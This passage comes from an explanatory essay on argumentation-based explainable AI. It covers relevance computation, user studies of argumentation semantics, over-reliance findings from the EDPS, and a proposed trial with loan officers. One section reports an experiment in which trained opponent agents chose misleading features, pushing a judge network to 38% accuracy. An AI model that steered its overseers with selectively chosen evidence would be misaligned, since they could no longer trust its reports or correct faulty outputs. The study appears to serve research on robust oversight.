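Relevance takes longer to compute. Under the police rules, which have 60 statements counting negations, the exact algorithm took 0.17 seconds on average, and 4.8 at most, to decide whether one fact was relevant. With a limit of ten minutes per problem, it solved all the synthetic problems with up to 90 statements, but only 13 of the 75 with 150. Finding every relevant question takes longer still, particularly when few facts are known, as at the start of a complaint.

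The deployed system predates the exact algorithm and also approximates relevance. Odekerken writes that the approximation works well for the fraud rules, but she hasn't tested its accuracy on other rules.

In the web shop system, if the possible values of each feature run from most to least suspicious, it is enough to test the shop with all its uncertain features at their most suspicious values, then with all of them at their least suspicious. If both tests give the same verdict, no values in between can change it. When features are ordered this way, both stability and relevance can be checked in polynomial time.

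The same shortcut works for tree-shaped QBAFs under DF-QuAD, because adding an argument for the claim never lowers the claim's strength, and adding an argument against it never raises it. The operator can therefore find the lowest possible strength by including every uncertain argument against the claim and leaving out every uncertain argument for it. Doing the reverse gives the highest possible strength. If both strengths are on the same side of the decision threshold, the operator can stop asking questions.

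### Stable and still wrong

This shortcut can give a dangerous answer for ibuprofen. In the earlier QBAF, suppose the physician knows that the drug helped this patient last year but doesn't know whether he has severe kidney disease. The recommendation has strength 0.96 without the disease and 0.51 with it. Both are above the threshold of 0.5, so the recommendation is stable and, by this test, she needn't check his kidneys. The calculation is correct, but as before, the other reasons outweigh the contraindication under DF-QuAD.

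An accept-or-reject framework can mislead her too. If she learns that the blood test belongs to another patient, T becomes stable and she can stop, even though nobody has tested this patient's kidneys. The framework contains no argument that his kidney function is unknown, so no completion takes this into account. Stability depends only on the arguments and facts that someone thought to list.

The police also face this problem in practice. The intake system and the analysts sometimes disagree because the police have since investigated the web shop and found it fraudulent. The system's advice may have been stable with respect to everything the complainant could say, but the investigation still overturned it.

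The rules are also hard to write. For completed fraud, a complainant must have waited at least five days after the promised delivery date. When the police extended the system to attempted fraud, experts found it hard to say whether the same condition should apply. The system could reach stable conclusions with either answer.

Stability also depends on treating the facts already entered as certain. If the complainant says by mistake that she didn't pay, the questions may stop at once. I would treat a stable result as a reason to stop asking the listed questions, but still have someone look for a missing argument or a false fact when a mistake would have serious consequences.

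### What comes closest for an attribution

An operator can't use feature attributions to decide when to stop asking questions, because they don't show which inputs are unverified or whether a different value would change the output. SHAP can give a nonzero score to an input that can't change the output and a zero score to a decisive one, so an operator who checked only the high-scoring inputs could waste her time or miss the input that matters.

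The closest equivalent is to search for input changes that flip the output. The operator keeps the verified inputs fixed and runs the model on every possible combination of the unverified ones. If the output never changes, it is stable with respect to the unverified inputs. In the loan example, once the bank has confirmed the applicant's career break, it can find out in two runs that it needn't verify her job. With many unverified inputs, a full search takes too long, and a partial search that finds no flip doesn't prove that the output is stable. If a logic solver can compute an abductive explanation, which is a set of inputs that guarantees the output, the operator can skip the search and verify only those inputs.

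For the web shop system, testing for relevance means searching for flips in the verdict. Odekerken proves that ruling out a possible value of an uncertain feature is relevant to a verdict exactly when some completion has that verdict but would lose it if the feature took that value instead.

However, a search over a model's inputs can't include a consideration that isn't an input. If the bank's model records career breaks but not the reasons for them, the search can't find that the applicant was on parental leave. Someone can add parental leave to an argumentation framework as an uncertain argument, which would give the bank a reason to ask her about it before confirming the refusal.

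## Evidence on whether operators decide better

The user studies of TalkToModel, DAX and descriptive accuracy and the ratings of the police intake system mainly measured what people thought of a system or its explanations. But people can trust or even understand an explanation and still make the wrong decision. None of these results shows whether operators catch more faulty outputs or overturn fewer sound ones.

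Researchers in the field openly acknowledge this gap. In *Can We Move Argumentative XAI into the Research & Innovation Mainstream?*, a workshop summary without formal peer review, Kampik, Rago and colleagues (2025) report few user studies, mostly one-off prototype software, and little interest from outside the argumentation community. They also report no major real-world successes, and count the widely used police system among the first steps. They complain that researchers often study mathematical properties of explanations without asking whether users want those properties.

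### SHAP against arguing agents

One experiment compared SHAP with argumentation by counting correct choices, but no person made the choices. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (Sukovic and Radanovic, 2024) used hospital records of 18,585 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The records describe a patient's state with 44 features. The 25 possible treatments combine five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure.

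The "judge" in this experiment is a small neural network. It receives two possible treatments and six of the 44 features, and scores each treatment on how well the features justify it. The researchers trained it on the assumption that the clinician's actual treatment is always better justified than a randomly chosen alternative. Accuracy therefore means how often the network scores the clinician's treatment higher, whether or not the patient recovered.

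With six random features, the network was right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the six features that SHAP ranked highest for a treatment program's decision, accuracy rose to about 70%. Features chosen by software agents that argued for the treatments gave better results than SHAP's. In a separate test, where the agents argued only for the clinician's treatment, accuracy was close to 90%.

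The comparison favours the agents because the researchers had trained them to choose features that raise this network's scores, while SHAP selects features that influenced the treatment program. In the 90% test, the agents also started from the treatment that counted as correct, but in a real system it isn't known which outputs are faulty. The agents' arguments were single features with no attacks or supports between them, so the experiment didn't test an argumentation framework. Sukovic and Radanovic describe the network as a proxy for a human judge. Testing whether it is a good proxy would require an experiment with clinicians.

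Their next test is more informative about the risks. For each agent, they trained an opponent to make the network prefer the wrong treatment, and each side contributed three features. Accuracy fell to 38%, worse than guessing, when the agent had learned to argue without an opponent, but stayed at about 85% when the agent had learned by debating. The order of play may partly explain the difference, since the first agent had to present all its features before the opponent replied, while the others took turns. Still, the 38% result shows that selected evidence can badly mislead a judge that can't look at the rest of the record.

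### Whether people evaluate arguments as the semantics do

If a system accepts a claim because someone has answered the only objection to it, the operator needs to see why that answer matters. Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning on conflicting information*, tested this kind of reasoning with 130 students at the University of Luxembourg. Each student read three to five short arguments, drew arrows to show which attacked which, and marked each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided. For both tasks, they answered alone, discussed their answers in a group, then answered alone again.

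In the simplest sets, as in the first flu example, B attacks A and C attacks B. Every standard semantics accepts A and C and rejects B. The students' most common answers matched this after the discussion, but before it their answers for A didn't differ significantly from an even split between the three options. Across all the sets, students drew 64% of the attacks the researchers intended when working alone and 80% after the discussion. Operators usually review outputs alone, so the results from before the discussion probably describe them better. Some of the improvement may have come from students going along with the majority.

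Other sets contained arguments that attack each other, where the semantics disagree. One set was about a specimen of amylase:

- A: An encyclopaedia from 1972 classes amylase as an enzyme, so the specimen is an enzyme.
- B: A 2006 article found that amylase is not an enzyme.
- C: A Harvard study corrects the article and concludes that amylase is a biologically active enzyme.
- D: An Oxford study corrects the article and concludes that amylase is a biologically inactive enzyme.

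C and D contradict each other, but B is wrong whichever of them is right. In sets with this structure, most students accepted A, rejected B and left C and D undecided. The preferred semantics gives the same result, because it accepts the arguments that belong to all of the largest admissible sets, here {A, C} and {A, D}. The grounded semantics leaves all four arguments undecided, because it starts from arguments that have no attacker, and here every argument has one.

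A third semantics, CF2, differs from the preferred semantics when three arguments attack each other in a circle. It may accept one of the three even though that argument can't defend itself. The table shows how often each semantics matched the students' individual answers. Guessing would match a third of them.

| Semantics | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 44.4% | 49.2% |
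| Preferred | 57.8% | 68.0% |
| CF2 | 59.6% | 72.4% |

CF2's lead over the preferred semantics depends on one set of arguments and 25 students. *An argumentation semantics for rational human evaluation of arguments* (Cramer and van der Torre, 2023) reports that an earlier experiment by Cramer and Guillaume also favoured CF2 and some related semantics. The paper proposes a variant, SCF2, whose principles are meant to fit what people consider a rational judgement.

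The poor result for the grounded semantics matters more in practice, because AA-CBR and the police systems use it. If an objection has two incompatible answers, such a system may leave undecided a claim that most people would accept, and an operator could mistake this cautious result for a fault. The problem doesn't arise in graphs without cycles, where all three semantics agree.

People's confidence in an argument also comes in degrees. *Empirically Testing Explanation Preferences in Computational Argumentation* (Scheffers, Bex and Brinkhuis, 2026) reviews an experiment by Rahwan and colleagues in which confidence in an argument fell when a second argument attacked it, and only partly recovered when a third argument attacked the second. An accept-or-reject framework restores the first argument completely, while DF-QuAD restores it partly. If all three arguments have a base score of 0.5,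 the first falls to 0.25 under attack and recovers to 0.375. This favours QBAFs, at least for showing to people.

### How much of an explanation people choose

Scheffers and colleagues asked 301 people, recruited online, to explain a claim by selecting from a list of arguments. In one scenario, the claim is that Stephen is guilty because Jessie saw him at the crime scene. Stephen's father counters that he and Stephen were having dinner, and Stephen says he has never been to the scene. Participants could answer both counterarguments by selecting the argument that neither man is a reliable witness, or answer them separately by selecting arguments about the father's poor memory and an old photograph of Stephen at the scene. Other scenarios had a third counterargument that needed its own answer.

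| | Two counterarguments | Three counterarguments |
|---|---|---|
| Selections that answered every counterargument, with nothing irrelevant | 50.9% | 17.7% |
| Expected from random selections of similar length | 32% | 8% |
| Selections of a single argument | 62% | 53% |

People did better than chance, but when there were three counterarguments, most people left at least one unanswered. Only 4.4% of their selections were the smallest complete explanation. Kampik and colleagues suspect that users may not want this kind of mathematically ideal answer.

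Scheffers and colleagues measured what participants selected, not whether a short explanation helps anyone decide, and the participants were laypeople with nothing at stake. The results therefore don't justify limiting operators to one argument. In the payment example, "the account changed hands" answers the objection about the customer's history but not the one about seasonal amounts. An interface could show one argument first, along with the number of objections it leaves open.

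The format of an explanation also matters. Vasileiou and colleagues cite a 2025 healthcare study by Rago and colleagues in which patients' and physicians' comprehension and trust depended on how the explanation was presented. Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic, whose 2022 work Kampik and colleagues cite, reported that people follow the principles of gradual semantics more closely when they see the arguments as a graph. Comparing a SHAP bar chart with an argument in words therefore doesn't show whether the reasons or the verbal format made the difference.

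### Persuasion, time and over-reliance

A fluent argument may persuade an operator of something false. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short case reports. Some of the reports came with a machine-learning recommendation and an explanation. The clinicians chose the right treatment significantly less often when the recommendation was wrong and the explanation was limited but easy to understand. The EDPS doesn't give the size of the drop. A short, well-written argument is also easy to understand, so it could have the same effect.

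Supporters of argumentation can reply that a graph also contains the case against the output, and that it breaks the reasoning into claims an operator can check one by one. The sepsis experiment partly supports the first point, since the agents trained in debate withstood an opponent much better. But the machine in an argumentative exchange offers arguments only for its own side, so the reply doesn't apply to every system. An operator in a hurry may also stop after reading one convincing argument.

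Reading arguments also takes time. Participants in the experiment by Scheffers and colleagues needed an average of 16.4 minutes, including instructions, for eight scenarios of about 194 words each, or roughly two minutes per scenario. At that rate, an operator who reviews 100 payments a day would spend almost three and a half hours reading arguments, before checking or correcting any of them. Vasileiou and colleagues list as an open question whether inspecting and correcting arguments takes longer than working without the system.

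An operator could open the graph only when an output looks doubtful. That would save most of the time she would otherwise spend reading graphs, but it wouldn't help her with faulty outputs that look fine.

The EDPS objects more broadly, listing "Transparency and explainable AI improve human oversight" among the flawed assumptions about human oversight. It reasons that explanations usually clarify a system's routine behaviour and may not reveal that a case is beyond the system's abilities, which is when oversight matters most. A coherent explanation can also make a biased model look legitimate.

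Argumentation can partly help, because it lets an operator add a consideration that the model lacks, such as parental leave. She still has to think of it, and the bank has to let her act on it. The EDPS adopts Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight. The operator needs a way to intervene, relevant information, the authority to override the system, and intentions that fit her role. A contestable argumentation system could provide the first two.

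The other two depend on her employer. Between 2014 and 2019, advisers at Poland's public employment service could formally override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories. They had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The EDPS also cites experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Participants were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and employees tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A better explanation does little to change the decisions of people who notice the bias and go along with it.

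### Evidence instead of a recommendation

An AI system's recommendation can mislead operators even without an explanation. In a 2023 study that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with ratings suggested by an AI system. When a suggested rating was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of their experience.

Tim Miller proposed a different approach, evaluative AI, in 2023. As Vasileiou and colleagues summarise it, the system gives people evidence for or against a decision instead of a single recommendation. A bipolar framework suits this well because it already contains the supporters and attackers of each option, so the interface only has to hide the final strengths. A physician treating knee pain would see the reasons for and against both ibuprofen and paracetamol, and choose for herself.

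This gives her more work, and the choice of evidence can still steer her. It may also leave out useful information, since an ArgLLM's pair of arguments was a worse guide to the answer than the model's own confidence in the claim. A physician who saw only the arguments might make up for this with her own knowledge of the patient, but the ArgLLM experiments didn't test whether she would.

### A trial of the whole approach

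A convincing trial needs outputs that the researchers already know are faulty or sound. Suppose a bank recruits loan officers and gives each of them 40 decisions from the same model, 10 of them faulty. The faults could come from a wrong entry, a bad rule, such as treating parental leave as an interruption of employment, or a fact in the file that the model ignores. The sound decisions should include a few surprising ones, so that officers can't succeed by rejecting whatever looks odd.

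The researchers assign the officers at random to four groups:

- Output only: the decision and the applicant's file.
- Attribution: the same, plus a SHAP list.
- Attribution with follow-up questions: the officer can also change inputs and rerun the model, as in TalkToModel.
- Argumentation: the officer gets a QBAF instead of the list, and can question it and add objections.

The first group tests whether explanations help at all, which the EDPS doubts. The third helps separate the benefit of arguments from the benefit of interaction. If officers decide better with argumentation than with the plain list, but no better than with the list and follow-up questions, the bank may not need a graph. All explanations should use the same format, such as short sentences, and the officers should work alone, as they normally do.

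The team must first check that the graph is faithful to the model. It could then add a few cases with deliberately false but plausible explanations, and score them separately to see which kind of explanation makes operators most likely to miss a fault.

The main scores are faults caught, false alarms and time. An officer who rejects every decision catches every fault, so the number of faults caught means little without the number of false alarms. Suppose officers with attributions catch 5 of the 10 faults and wrongly reject 3 of the 30 sound decisions, while officers with argumentation catch 6 and wrongly reject 9. If 2% of the bank's real decisions are faulty, then in every 1,000 decisions the officers with argumentation would catch two more faults (12 instead of 10) but raise 196 more false alarms (294 instead of 98), which few banks would accept.

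Officers should also give their reason for each rejection, since someone can reject a faulty decision for a bad reason. In the argumentation group, the researchers should count how many decisions changed from sound to wrong because of an officer's objection. Questionnaires about satisfaction, trust and understanding are still worthwhile, as long as the researchers report the answers separately from the decision results.

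The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose officers catch half the faults on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between officers. The researchers would then need about 71 officers per group, or 284 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. Correcting for several comparisons would raise the number.

Time matters most if the bank can't review every decision. An officer who spends one minute per case with attributions would catch 5 faults in 40 minutes, or 7.5 an hour, while one who spends two minutes per case with argumentation would catch 6 in 80 minutes, or 4.5 an hour. The bank would then catch more faults in the same time by giving its officers attributions and having them review twice as many decisions.
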